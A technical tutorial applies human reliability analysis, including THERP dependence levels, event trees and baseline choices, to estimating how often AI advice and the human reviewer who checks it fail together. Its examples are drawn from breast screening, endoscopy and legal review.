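# Modeling dependence between AI advice and the human check on it

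## Why multiplying two error rates overstates a checked AI system

In many workplaces, an AI system now proposes an answer and a person checks it before anyone acts on it. Breast-screening software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a program makes a recommendation on each requirement for a default judgment (the ruling a court can make against a defendant who never responds), and a person reviews it. We call the AI's output the *advice* and the person who checks it and makes the final decision the *reviewer*.

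People who have to show that such a system is safe usually want to quantify how much the check helps. For that they need the rate of *joint failure*, the share of cases in which both the advice and the final decision are wrong. A quick way to estimate it is to multiply the AI's error rate by the reviewer's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) does this for people and AI systems looking for hazards. If a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 40%, the product puts the share that both miss at 8%. The paper says that the benefit depends on the two having weakly correlated errors, but the multiplication assumes no correlation. If the errors are positively correlated, the true rate can be several times higher.

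### The identity and the assumption

Engineers met this problem in nuclear power plants decades ago. *Human reliability analysis* (HRA) is the branch of safety engineering that estimates the probability of human error for use in risk models. Its basic quantity is the *human error probability*, the number of errors of a given type divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, an early and very influential draft prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

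Swain and Guttmann distinguish three probabilities that are easily confused. The *basic* probability is the chance of an error on a task considered alone. For a reviewer, that is the error rate without any advice. The *conditional* probability is the chance of an error on one task given failure, or success, on another. The *joint* probability is the chance of an error on every task. Two tasks are *independent* if the conditional probability is the same whether the other task succeeded or failed.

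The three fit together in one line:

P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given AI wrong)

This is true of any AI and any reviewer, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. Someone assumes independence when they replace the second factor, which they usually don't have, with the reviewer's unaided error rate.

Suppose the AI errs on 5% of cases and the unaided reviewer on 10%. Multiplying these rates predicts that both will fail on 0.5% of cases. But if wrong advice is persuasive enough that the reviewer errs on half of the cases where it appears, both will fail on 5% × 50% = 2.5%. In 10,000 cases, the AI gives wrong advice 500 times and the reviewer lets 250 of those errors through, rather than the predicted 50. Both original error rates may be accurate, so measuring them again on a bigger sample would not reveal the mistake.

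The 50% is an assumption, and the real figure may be lower. In the default-judgment study, reviewers relied on some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, which suggests a figure below one half. At 50%, however, 40% × 50% = 20% of hazards in the example get past both the AI and the person. The person alone also missed 20%, so the 12-percentage-point improvement calculated by multiplying the two error rates disappears.

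Swain and Guttmann warn that an analyst who "naively" assumes independence can significantly underestimate how much people contribute to failures. In their example, an operator must reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance, and the system works if either is open. The chance of forgetting a valve is 0.01, so multiplying gives 0.0001 for forgetting both. But an operator who forgets one will also forget the other, so the correct probability is 0.01, a hundred times higher. When one person checks another's work, the probability that both err is the square of one person's error probability if the two are equally accurate and there is no dependence between them, a situation Swain and Guttmann call "most unusual".

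The identity covers only joint failures. A reviewer can also overrule correct advice, and those errors count toward the overall error rate of the final decisions.

### Shared difficulty and influence

The reviewer's unaided error rate differs from the rate in the identity in two ways, each corresponding to a separate source of dependence. It averages over all cases instead of only those the AI gets wrong, and it measures how the reviewer performs without seeing the AI's advice.

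*Shared difficulty* means that the same cases are hard for both the AI and the reviewer, even if neither sees the other's answer. Swain and Guttmann describe a man checking his own tax return, where he has written a 3 that looks like an 8. If he read it as an 8 the first time he added the column, he will probably do so again. A stranger adding the same column would have the same trouble, even without knowing the man's total.

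*Influence* arises when seeing the advice changes the reviewer's judgment. The same handbook gives an example from an assembly plant. The written procedure required an inspector to look up the correct torque for a bolt in his own documents, then watch the assembler tighten it. In practice the inspector, Joe, asked the assembler for the correct torque. The assembler told him, applied the wrench, and looked at Joe instead of the meter until Joe said OK. Analysts would normally expect such an inspection to catch nine errors in ten. This one caught essentially none, so using the normal figure would understate the rate of joint failure by a factor of ten.

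Missing advice can also affect a person's decision. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, give the example of a computer tool that highlights targets on a radar screen. If the tool fails to highlight a target, even an experienced operator may miss it, though he would have spotted it without the tool.

A reviewer who never sees the AI's advice can still tend to fail on the same cases as the AI, because some cases are hard for both. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) explains this with breast screening. If the radiologist and the software search an X-ray separately, the success of one has no bearing on the success of the other for that particular X-ray. Across many X-rays, their successes are related, because a tumour that is faint for one may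 well be faint for the other. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) lists as a standard simplification the assumption that human and algorithm are independent once the true answer is fixed, and links it to an idealised setting in which neither has the other's output. Working separately doesn't guarantee this independence, because some cancers are harder to see than others.

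How much can shared difficulty do by itself? An appendix to the 1980 handbook, by the statistician R. G. Easterling, gives a formula that holds both sources at once. Sort the cases by the conditions under which the two tasks take place, work out joint failure within each condition, and average:

P(both wrong) = sum over conditions of P(condition) × P(AI wrong in that condition) × P(reviewer wrong, given AI wrong, in that condition)

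Easterling wrote it for two human tasks, but nothing in it depends on that. Take the 5% and 10% again, and say that a fifth of the cases are hard. The AI errs on 17% of the hard cases and 2% of the easy ones, which averages 5%. The unaided reviewer errs on 30% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones, which averages 10%. Let the two work separately, and let their errors be independent within each group. Joint failure is then

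0.2 × 0.17 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.011

or 1.1%, already more than double the product. On the cases that the AI gets wrong, the reviewer's unaided error rate is 22%, since most of those cases are hard. If seeing the wrong advice then pushes 22% up to 50%, joint failure reaches the 2.5% of the earlier example. Of the two percentage points that the multiplication missed, shared difficulty accounts for 0.6 and influence for 1.4. (The numbers are invented, and a different split would fit the same totals.)

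### Why the difference matters in practice

Swain and Guttmann separate *common-cause* dependence, where some condition affects both tasks, from *direct* dependence, where the outcome of one task affects the other. Shared difficulty is an example of the first, and influence is an example of the second. Swain and Guttmann call this distinction "not very useful" and say they don't try to tell the two apart in practical work, because almost all dependence in human performance works through the person's state of mind. For example, an operator's slip on one task affects the next through how the operator reacts to it.

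That may be fair for an operator working through a row of valves, but it seems much less fair for a reviewer with AI advice, because an experimenter can withhold the advice and see what changes.

Measuring shared difficulty requires the reviewer and the AI to work separately on the same cases, and then counting how often both err. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses the term *excess joint error* for the amount by which the rate at which both err exceeds the product of their error rates (statisticians would call it a covariance). In the example with hard and easy cases, it is 0.6 percentage points.

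Measuring the advice's influence requires a different comparison, between decisions made with and without the advice on the same cases, limited to those where the advice is wrong. The default-judgment study comes close to this by counting the cases where assisted reviewers relied on an incorrect recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the requirement right.

Comparing the reviewer's overall accuracy with and without the AI cannot show whether wrong advice causes more errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* points out that assistance can make people more accurate where the AI is right and less accurate where it is wrong, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. In the running example, wrong advice raises the reviewer's error rate from 22% to 50% on the 5% of cases where the AI errs. If correct advice lowers it from 9.4% to 7.9% on the other 95%, the reviewer is wrong on 10%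 of all cases with or without the AI. A trial that reported only this total would show no effect, although the rate of joint failure had more than doubled.

Data from assisted reviewers alone can also mislead in the other direction, by making bad advice appear to cause errors that it did not cause. In an illustration by Strigini and colleagues, readers fail on difficult cancers 90% of the time when the software has failed and 40% of the time when it has succeeded. This gap could arise even if the software's output does not affect the readers at all, because the "difficult" group may mix somewhat easier cancers, on which both tend to succeed, with very hard ones, on which both tend to fail. Establishing whether the output affects them may take more extensive trials, they add, which may not be feasible.

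The remedies also differ. Asking the reviewer to commit to an answer before seeing the advice is meant to reduce influence. In the example, this would lower joint failure from 2.5% to 1.1% at best. Lowering it further requires making the hard cases easier for the AI, the reviewer or both, for instance by giving the reviewer information that the AI did not have. Influence can also lead to missed targets in ways other than complacency, the usual explanation. Alberdi and colleagues describe, for example, a reviewer who spends so long dismissing false alarms that they never finish searching. An extra step before the advice appears could add to that reviewer's time pressure and make the problem worse.

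### How high and how low joint failure can go

Probability theory limits how often the AI and the human check can fail together, even if only their separate error rates are known. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) describes these limits in terms of overlap. Two sets of errors overlap most when the smaller lies entirely inside the larger, so the joint failure rate cannot exceed the smaller rate. The joint rate can be zero if the sets share no errors, which is possible unless the two rates add up to more than 100%. For rates of 5% and 10%, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0% to 5%. Multiplying them gives 0.5%, which is within that range, but the rates alone give no reason to prefer that value.

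Herberger and Boring use these limits to criticize THERP, which sorts dependence into five levels. The highest level treats the second failure as certain once the first has occurred, whatever the two error rates. If the AI errs on 10% of cases and the reviewer on 5%, this level puts joint failure at 10%, which is impossible because the two can't fail together more often than the reviewer fails overall.

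The objection holds as long as the reviewer's error rate stays at 5%, as it does when the reviewer and the AI work separately. But seeing the AI's advice can change that rate. A reviewer who copies every answer from the AI has a final error rate of 10%, however accurate they would have been alone, and the joint failure rate is also 10%. So when the reviewer sees the advice, the AI's own error rate is the only safe upper limit on joint failure that can be known beforehand, and the reviewer's unaided error rate can be too low.

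The joint failure rate can also be lower than the product of the two error rates, if the reviewer is especially good at the cases the AI gets wrong. Strigini and colleagues call this useful diversity. Swain and Guttmann recognise that one failure can make the next less likely, as when someone who has just made a mistake takes extra care. They leave this effect out of their model because they think it is relatively rare in nuclear plants.

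There is some reason to be more hopeful about people and machines. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software written and tested by AI models, argues that a human reviewer and a generative model should fail in different places because they have different training and aims. Its evidence includes small alterations to images that reliably defeat image classifiers but affect people only under severe time limits, and then much less. But attackers design those images to defeat machines, so they are weak evidence about errors on a blurred X-ray or an ambiguous record. The paper treats the independence of a given human from a given machine as something to measure, and adds that a badly organised review easily destroys it.

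## Defining the errors, the order of work and the baseline

Before choosing any numbers, an analyst has to specify what counts as an error, when the reviewer sees the AI's advice, and which unaided error rate to use as the baseline. Two analysts studying the same reviewers and AI system can report different rates of joint failure if one counts missed cancers per patient and the other counts missed tumours per X-ray.

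### The four outcomes

Reliability engineers often lay out a problem like this as an *event tree*, which follows a case through a series of events and branches at each one. Here the tree branches twice. The advice is right or wrong, and then the final decision is right or wrong. That gives four outcomes:

- *Joint failure*: the advice is wrong and so is the final decision.
- *Catch*: the advice is wrong but the final decision is right.
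- *Harmful override*: the advice is right but the final decision is wrong.
- *Both right*.

In the running example, the AI errs on 5% of cases, and the reviewer errs on 50% of those and 7.9% of the rest. Out of 10,000 cases, that makes 250 joint failures, 250 catches, about 750 harmful overrides and 8,750 cases where both are right. So three quarters of the wrong final decisions follow correct advice. ("Override" is a slightly loose word. A radiologist can miss a tumour that the software marked correctly without ever deciding to reject the mark.)

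Many studies report enough to fill in the tree. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers often measure reliance on good and bad outputs separately. Other studies report only overall accuracy with and without the AI, which is not enough.

Human reliability analysis doesn't automatically give the AI its own branch. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the field's methods have set categories for types of task and for the conditions that affect performance, and that an AI adviser doesn't fit neatly into any of them. They suggest that an analyst could treat the AI as part of the human-machine interface, or as a matter of task complexity or training. But that would only raise or lower the reviewer's error probability in every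 case, without singling out the cases where the advice is wrong, so the model couldn't represent joint failure. They also warn that an AI that keeps learning will quickly make any analysis out of date, which is a good reason to tie the numbers to one fixed version of the AI.

### What counts as an error

A *false negative* is a missed cancer, and a *false positive* is an alarm about a healthy patient. Strigini and colleagues use the same equations for both errors but model them separately, and they work through only the case of patients with cancer. Pooling the two errors can hide the more serious failures. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. The software misses 12 of the cancers and wrongly marks 994 healthy women. The radiologist also misses 9 of those 12 cancers, but recalls only 50 of the 994 healthy women. The radiologist therefore errs on 75% of the cancers the software missed,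 but on only 6% of all the cases where the software was wrong (59 of 1,006).

Advice can also be wrong because it is missing. Alberdi and colleagues take up a distinction that Skitka and colleagues drew in their research on aviation monitoring. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the automated aid gave no alert. In an *error of commission*, a person follows the aid's wrong advice even though better evidence contradicts it. (Swain and Guttmann use the same two terms differently, for skipping a step and for doing it wrongly.)

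With a tool that only raises alerts, omissions lead to false negatives and commissions to false positives. If the tool can also label a growth "benign", a commission can cause a false negative too, because a reviewer who wrongly accepts the label misses a cancer. Estimating omissions and commissions separately is useful because they can have different causes. For example, Alberdi and colleagues describe operators who learn from experience that areas without an alert are usually harmless, and so search them less. The designers of the breast-screening software never meant an unmarked area to count as cleared, but an analyst still has to treat a missing mark on a tumour as wrong advice. Otherwise, these omissions won't be counted as joint failures.

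If the AI and the reviewer both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they have given the same answer. When a question has more possible answers, as a diagnosis does, they can both be wrong but give different answers. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use two measures to compare the errors people and AI models make when recognising distorted images. *Error consistency* measures whether they get the same images wrong, and *misclassification agreement* measures whether they also give the same wrong label.

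Two different wrong answers are still a joint failure because the final decision is wrong either way, but an analyst should record them separately from identical ones. A reviewer who reaches an answer and then sees different advice knows that at least one of the two is wrong, and can look again. Identical errors give no such warning, and they may be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested pairs of language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If wrong models chose randomly among those options, they would agree a third of the time, but the paper found substantially more agreement than chance would produce. The figure could be quite different for a person and a model. The mathematics also gets harder, as *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) notes, because the probabilities depend on which wrong answer the person gives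 and how often the model matches it.

The analyst also has to choose the unit for counting errors. Suppose an X-ray shows one tumour, the software marks a harmless spot elsewhere, and the radiologist recalls the patient because of that spot. The recall is correct if errors are counted by patient, but if they are counted by finding, both the software and the radiologist missed the tumour. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this kind of software. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) ties the choice of unit to the software's intended use and expected effect on clinical practice, and recommends fixing the scoring rules before the evaluation begins.

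A manager may want a figure per shift instead. With a joint failure rate of 2.5% and 40 cases a shift, the expected number of joint failures is one per shift. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or 64%, but only if joint failures are independent of each other. If they cluster, perhaps because the reviewer is sometimes exhausted, the average is still one per shift, but more shifts have none and a few have several.

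All of these counts depend on the reference answer, which can be wrong. If the AI and the reviewer both correctly judge a patient healthy but the reference wrongly lists a cancer, the study records a joint failure that never happened.

### Three orders of work

A reviewer can study the case and commit to an answer before the advice appears, read the advice before looking at the case, or see both from the start.

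If the reviewer answers first, the tree gains a third branch, for whether that first answer was right, and the four outcomes become eight. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, give each of the eight a name, such as "detrimental over-reliance" for a reviewer who starts out right and follows wrong advice. For the cases with wrong advice, the analyst now needs three probabilities: that the first answer is wrong, that a reviewer who starts wrong stays wrong, and that a reviewer who starts right ends up wrong. They combine as follows:

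P(final wrong, given AI wrong) = P(first wrong, given AI wrong) × P(stays wrong) + P(first right, given AI wrong) × P(ends up wrong)

In the running example, the reviewer's first answer is wrong on 22% of these cases. If every wrong first answer stays wrong, 36% of the right ones must become wrong to produce the final error rate of 50%, since 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.36 = 0.50. To count harmful overrides as well, the analyst needs three matching probabilities for the cases with correct advice.

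If the reviewer sees the case and the advice together, there is no first answer to record. The analyst can calculate joint failure using only the final error rates given wrong advice and given right advice, but can't tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Largely for this reason, 20 of the 22 studies of how people rely on AI that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* collected a first answer. The names of these arrangements can mislead. In the heart-tracing (ECG) experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, readers in the "AI-first" group saw the AI's diagnosis together with the tracing, so an analyst should model that group as seeing the case and the advice together.

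If the reviewer reads the advice before opening the case, the same two error rates apply, but the reviewer may never open the case. Adding a branch for this possibility can help. Suppose a reviewer accepts 20% of wrong recommendations without opening the case, examines the rest, and errs on 30% of those. The probability that the reviewer errs when the advice is wrong is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%.

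The model should use the order people actually follow, which may differ from the one in the instructions. Strigini and colleagues point out that a clinic can ask radiologists to read the X-ray first without the software's marks, but may have nothing in place to stop them from looking at the marks straight away, perhaps without realising it.

### Choosing the baseline

To separate influence from shared difficulty, an analyst needs the right unaided error rate as a baseline. Write *k* for the reviewer's unaided error rate over all cases, *k*(wrong) for the unaided error rate on the cases the AI gets wrong, and *q*(wrong) for the error rate on those same cases with the advice. The gap between the average reviewer and the reviewer with wrong advice then splits into two parts:

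*q*(wrong) − *k* = [*k*(wrong) − *k*] + [*q*(wrong) − *k*(wrong)]

The first bracket is shared difficulty and the second is influence. In the running example, the 40-point gap between 10% and 50% consists of 12 points of shared difficulty and 28 points of influence. An analyst who uses the average rate as the baseline attributes all 40 points to influence.

With real data, the mistake can be larger. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* gives counts from seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians recorded an answer before seeing any advice. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of growths in the bowel with the help of a real AI tool. Their first diagnosis was wrong 23% of the time overall, but 48% of the time when the AI was wrong. After seeing the wrong advice, they were wrong 58% of the time. Wrong advice therefore seems to add 35 percentage points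 when compared with the overall rate, but it adds only 10 when compared with the right baseline, the 48% rate for first diagnoses on the same cases. In an ECG study with a simulated AI, the same three rates were 41%, 67% and 71%, so the apparent effect falls from about 31 points to 4.

In the bowel study, multiplying the separate error rates of the AI and the endoscopist predicts that both will be wrong in 6.3% of readings. In fact, the AI and the endoscopist's first diagnosis were both wrong in 13.0% of readings, and the AI and the final diagnosis were both wrong in 15.7%. So about 70% of the gap between 6.3% and 15.7% was there before the endoscopists saw the AI's advice.

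Even the 10 points are a net figure. When the AI was wrong, 36% of the endoscopists' correct first diagnoses became incorrect, but 18% of their incorrect ones became correct. Wrong advice is unlikely to explain those corrections. Some may come from looking a second time, which could also explain some of the changes from correct to incorrect. The FDA warns that extra reading time can be confounded with the effect of the software in studies like this.

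Using the average can also hide influence. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose among many possible treatment plans, and in one condition the AI listed plans to consider. Clinicians without the AI chose one of the listed plans 15.6% of the time overall, but only 1.8% of the time in the cases where the list was poor. Clinicians who saw the poor lists chose from them 17.8% of the time. Compared with the average, that is an increase of about 2 points, but compared with the same cases it is 16. (Only three cases had poor lists, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.)

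One of the two usual ways to measure *k*(wrong) is to record the reviewer's first answer just before showing the advice. This is convenient, but people who know that help is coming may not answer as they would alone. The FDA worries that radiologists will report too little on the first reading, which would make the software look more helpful than it is. For missed cancers, this under-reporting would also make wrong advice look less harmful, because the baseline would already include misses that a radiologist working alone would have avoided. The FDA suggests ending some randomly chosen cases after the first reading, and revealing which ones only after the radiologist has answered.

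The other way is to have reviewers read the same cases without the AI in a separate session. If the same people do both, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they don't remember the cases. This works for any order of work, but comparing readings from different days adds noise.

Either way, the result applies only to the AI in the study. Suppose developers improve the AI in the running example so that it never errs on easy cases. Its error rate falls from 5% to 3.4%, but all its remaining errors are on hard cases. The unaided reviewer's error rate on the cases the AI gets wrong therefore rises from 22% to 30%, which makes the reviewer a weaker check on the AI's remaining errors.

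Published rates also need care, because the same word can refer to different fractions. Raees and Papangelis describe an older usage in which *over-reliance* means any wrong final decision after wrong advice, and a newer one that counts only reviewers who started out right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) supports the narrower definition because nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that matched their first answer. In the bowel study, the older definition gives 58% and the newer one 36%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that people were misled in 1.7% of the times they were initially correct. If those times include cases where the AI was also right, the equivalent figure for the bowel study is 6.6%. Using 6.6% in the event tree as the chance that wrong advice misleads a reviewer would understate that chance by a factor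 of more than five.

### Quantities and symbols

The estimate needs the following quantities, for one kind of error and one unit of analysis at a time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example | Bowel study |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | AI error rate | 5% | 27% |
| *k* | Unaided error rate, all cases | 10% | 23% |
| *k*(wrong) | Unaided error rate where the AI is wrong | 22% | 48% |
| *k*(right) | Unaided error rate where the AI is right | 9.4% | 14% |
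| *q*(wrong) | Final error rate after wrong advice | 50% | 58% |
| *q*(right) | Final error rate after right advice | 7.9% | 5.5% |
| *m* | Share of right first answers that end up wrong after wrong advice | 36% | 36% |
| *J* | Joint failure rate, *p* × *q*(wrong) | 2.5% | 15.7% |
| *E* | Error rate of all final decisions, *J* + (1 − *p*) × *q*(right) | 10% | 20% |

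## Assigning a dependence level with THERP

An analyst filling in the event tree may know how often the AI errs and how often the reviewer errs unaided, but usually has to estimate *q*(wrong), the reviewer's error rate after wrong advice. To do this with THERP, the analyst judges how strongly failure on one task raises the chance of failure on the next, picks one of five *dependence levels*, and puts the reviewer's unaided error rate into the equation for that level.

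Swain and Guttmann list the dependence model third among their methods for estimating conditional probabilities, as a further aid to judgment. The best method is to have people do both tasks many times and count failures on the second task separately after failures and after successes on the first. Without data, an analyst can judge the probabilities directly, which Swain and Guttmann say they often do themselves. Data always take precedence over the model, and an analyst choosing between the model and a direct judgment should use whichever estimate they trust more.

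Their example of a direct judgment is a technician who calibrates three instruments using test equipment that he may have set up wrongly. The chance of a setup error is 0.01. If he makes one, the first instrument will seem to need adjusting, and he will adjust it without suspecting his setup. When the second also seems to be off, they judge that he has a 0.9 chance of becoming suspicious and rechecking his setup. Otherwise he adjusts the second and third as well. The probability that all three instruments end up wrong is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

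They then suppose that half the setup errors are large. A large error gets past him only one time in a thousand, because the first instrument alone will usually make him suspicious. The total falls to about 0.0005, nearly all of it from small errors. An analyst could likewise separate plausible wrong answers from absurd ones in AI advice. That may improve the estimate more than a long debate about dependence levels would.

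### The five equations

In the table, *k* is the probability of error on the second task considered alone, and *s* = 1 − *k* is the probability of success.

| Dependence level | *d* | Probability of failure, if the first task failed | Probability of success, if the first task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *k* | *s* |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | (1 + 19*s*)/20 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | (1 + 6*s*)/7 |
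| High | 1/2 | (1 + *k*)/2 | (1 + *s*)/2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write the five failure equations as one:

P(second fails, given first failed) = *d* + (1 − *d*)*k*

Here *d* is the *degree of dependence*. The success equations follow the same pattern, so the chance of an error on the second task after a success on the first is (1 − *d*)*k*.

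The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged as *k* + *d*(1 − *k*). The cases the reviewer would have got wrong anyway stay wrong, and a share *d* of the cases they would have got right also go wrong. So *d* is the same quantity as *m* in the event tree if no reviewer who starts out wrong corrects themselves. In the running example, *m* is 36%, which lies between moderate and high dependence. That figure takes *k* to be 22%, the reviewer's error rate on the cases the AI gets wrong. If *k* is instead the overall error rate of 10%, *d* has to be 44% to give the same 50% result.

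The next table gives the probability that the second task fails after the first has failed, for four values of *k*.

| Dependence level | *k* = 0.1% | *k* = 1% | *k* = 10% | *k* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Low | 5.1% | 6.0% | 14.5% | 33.5% |
| Moderate | 14.4% | 15.1% | 22.9% | 40% |
| High | 50.05% | 50.5% | 55% | 65% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

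When *k* is small, the result depends almost entirely on the dependence level. Under high dependence, raising *k* from 0.1% to 1% adds less than half a percentage point to the result. But moving from zero to low dependence at *k* = 0.1% multiplies the result by 51. Swain and Guttmann consider this an advantage because they have little confidence in very low error probabilities.

THERP's general figure for a slip on a nuclear plant task is 0.3%. Reviewing AI advice is often much harder. The endoscopists in the bowel study were wrong 23% of the time before seeing any advice, and at error rates that high, *k* matters as well as the level.

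*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), a companion to the handbook, lets analysts replace the three middle equations with 5%, 15% and 50%, but only if *k* is 1% or less. If an analyst ignored this condition and used 5% for a low-dependence reviewer with an unaided error rate of 10%, the estimate would imply that wrong advice halves the reviewer's error rate.

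The equations also require the analyst to know which task comes first. In the running example the AI does, and the joint failure rate under high dependence is 5% × 55% = 2.75%. With the reviewer first, it would be 10% × 52.5% = 5.25%, which is more than the AI's total error rate. A reviewer who reads the advice before deciding comes second, but if the two work separately, there is no order and the equations give two different joint failure rates. (For complete dependence, Swain and Guttmann suggest averaging the two error probabilities when the order is unknown.) The equations therefore suit cases where the advice influences the reviewer better than cases where both fail because the task is hard.

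In a longer series of tasks, the model accounts only for each task's dependence on the one immediately before it. Swain and Guttmann give an example of three tasks with error probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, with low dependence between the first two and high dependence between the last two. The chance of failing all three is 0.001 × 0.053 × 0.50, or about 27 in a million, compared with 0.015 in a million if the tasks were independent. Swain and Guttmann admit that ignoring earlier tasks is "not entirely valid". Ignoring them would be a poor assumption for a second reviewer who can see both the first reviewer's decision and the AI's advice.

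### Where the values of *d* came from

Swain and Guttmann tried other ways to space the levels. On a logarithmic scale, low dependence between two tasks with error probabilities of 0.003 each gave a joint probability of about 0.00004, which they thought so small that analysts would often underestimate the influence of human error. Another scale put low, moderate and high dependence at about 25%, 50% and 75%. This made the step from zero to low much too big, because it multiplied the probability of joint failure by about 25 for two tasks with error probabilities of 1% each. They settled on 5%, 15% (in practice one seventh, or 14.3%) and 50% as "interim values", and doubted that anyone would ever fully resolve the problem.

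So they chose the values because the resulting joint probabilities looked realistic to people who knew the work. Yang and Park write that the values had no "documented technical basis", but that engineers have used the equations unchanged for more than forty years. This criticism is slightly unfair because the 1980 draft explains the reasoning behind the values, though it gives no measurements to support them.

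THERP has no level between high and complete dependence because, according to Swain and Guttmann, one would change the joint probability very little. Moving from high to complete dependence less than doubles that probability. A factor of two is tolerable in a reactor study, where error probabilities may be uncertain by a factor of several, but it matters more to someone deciding whether a human check is worth having. In the running example, the reviewer catches 45% of the AI's errors under high dependence and none under complete dependence, so no level describes a reviewer who catches 20%.

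Yang and Park try to estimate *d* from data. If the first action failed in *f* trials, and both actions failed in *b* of those, then solving the unified equation for *d* gives

*d* = (*b* − *fk*) / (*f*(1 − *k*))

They set any negative result to zero. With the running example's 500 wrong recommendations, 250 joint failures and an overall *k* of 10%, the formula gives the 44% mentioned above.

Yang and Park's data come from students who operated a simplified nuclear plant simulator and had to raise a reactor from 2% to 50% power. Professionals made too few errors on the simulator to provide useful data. There were 12 to 16 trials for each of eight pairs of actions, and the estimates of *d* were roughly 20%, 25%, 33%, 50%, 53%, 53%, 100% and 100%. All eight are above THERP's moderate level, and they conclude that no single level can represent the estimates adequately.

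These numbers are very rough. Each rests on one or two joint failures, and one of the 100% values comes from a single trial in which both actions failed. The 20% value comes from one joint failure in five first-action failures, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 72% for the conditional probability. The list also includes only pairs with at least one joint failure, so it omits pairs that showed no sign of dependence.

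The assumed value of *k* is a bigger problem. Yang and Park argue that earlier actions had already influenced every action in the experiment, so they couldn't estimate an error rate free of dependence from the data. They took 0.001 from SPAR-H, a later human reliability method. But the students failed the first action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials. If their true basic error rate on the second action was 10%, the lowest estimate of *d* falls from 20% to 11%. At 20%, it falls to zero. When *k* is this small, nearly every failure on the second action that follows a failure on the first counts as evidence of dependence, even if the student just found both actions hard.

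They also ran a regression to find what affects *d*. Its *p*-values imply that it used roughly 45 pairs, so the eight must be examples. The estimated *d* was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions were in different areas of the display, 40 points lower when they were different types of task and 22 points lower when the errors were of different types. But it was 28 points higher when the actions involved different cognitive activities. Yang and Park suggest that these pairs may be successive phases of one job, such as diagnosis and then response. Whether the instructions were on the same page of the paper procedure made no significant difference. The regression explains 37% of the variation, and Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary. It lends some support to THERP's advice about closeness and similarity, but none to the particular values of 5%, 15% and 50%.

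A study of AI advice could use the same formula with less guesswork, because the experimenters can measure *k* by withholding the advice.

### Choosing a level

Bell and Swain recommend that the analyst first ask whether the two actions are completely independent, and then whether they are completely dependent, meaning that failure on one makes failure on the other certain. They consider these questions relatively easy. If the answer to both is no, the analyst picks low dependence for a situation much closer to zero dependence than to complete dependence, high for one very close to complete, and moderate if neither description clearly fits.

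THERP's other method is to estimate the percentage of the time that complete dependence will occur and take the nearest level. The two methods sometimes give different levels. A reviewer who accepts half of all wrong advice is at the high level by the percentage method, but few people would describe that reviewer as very close to complete dependence. The word "moderate" can also mislead, since that level corresponds to complete dependence in one case in seven.

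Swain and Guttmann give several guidelines for the middle levels but stress that there are no set rules. Dependence increases when two events happen close together in space or time, as when an operator uses neighbouring controls at about the same moment. It also increases when the events are functionally related. The relation is strongest if the operator thinks of two items as a single unit, so that if he remembers one, he will remember the other. An example is a pair of switches that he always turns together, one with each hand.

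The level can still depend on the type of error. An operator who forgets one switch of the pair forgets both, but if the switches turn in opposite directions, turning one the wrong way doesn't mean he will also turn the other the wrong way. Swain and Guttmann "regrettably" offer no detailed guidance on judging functional relations, and say that the operator's own perception is what matters.

In THERP, dependence between people increases with similarity in status, training, responsibility and "many social and psychological factors". THERP does not specify those factors, so the analyst has to identify them.

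When in doubt between two levels, the analyst should choose the higher. This is cautious for joint failure, but Swain and Guttmann note that it has the opposite effect on the path where everything goes right. For AI advice the effect can be awkward. If the analyst uses the same *d* after right and wrong advice, the error rate of all final decisions works out as

*E* = *dp* + (1 − *d*)*k*

which is a weighted average of the AI's error rate and the reviewer's. In the running example the AI is the more accurate of the two, so raising the level from zero to high lowers the overall error rate from 10% to 7.5%, even as joint failure rises from 0.5% to 2.75%. An analyst who picks the high level to be safe has made the system as a whole look better. Bell and Swain warn that dependence may differ between the success and failure paths, so it is safer to choose a level for each.

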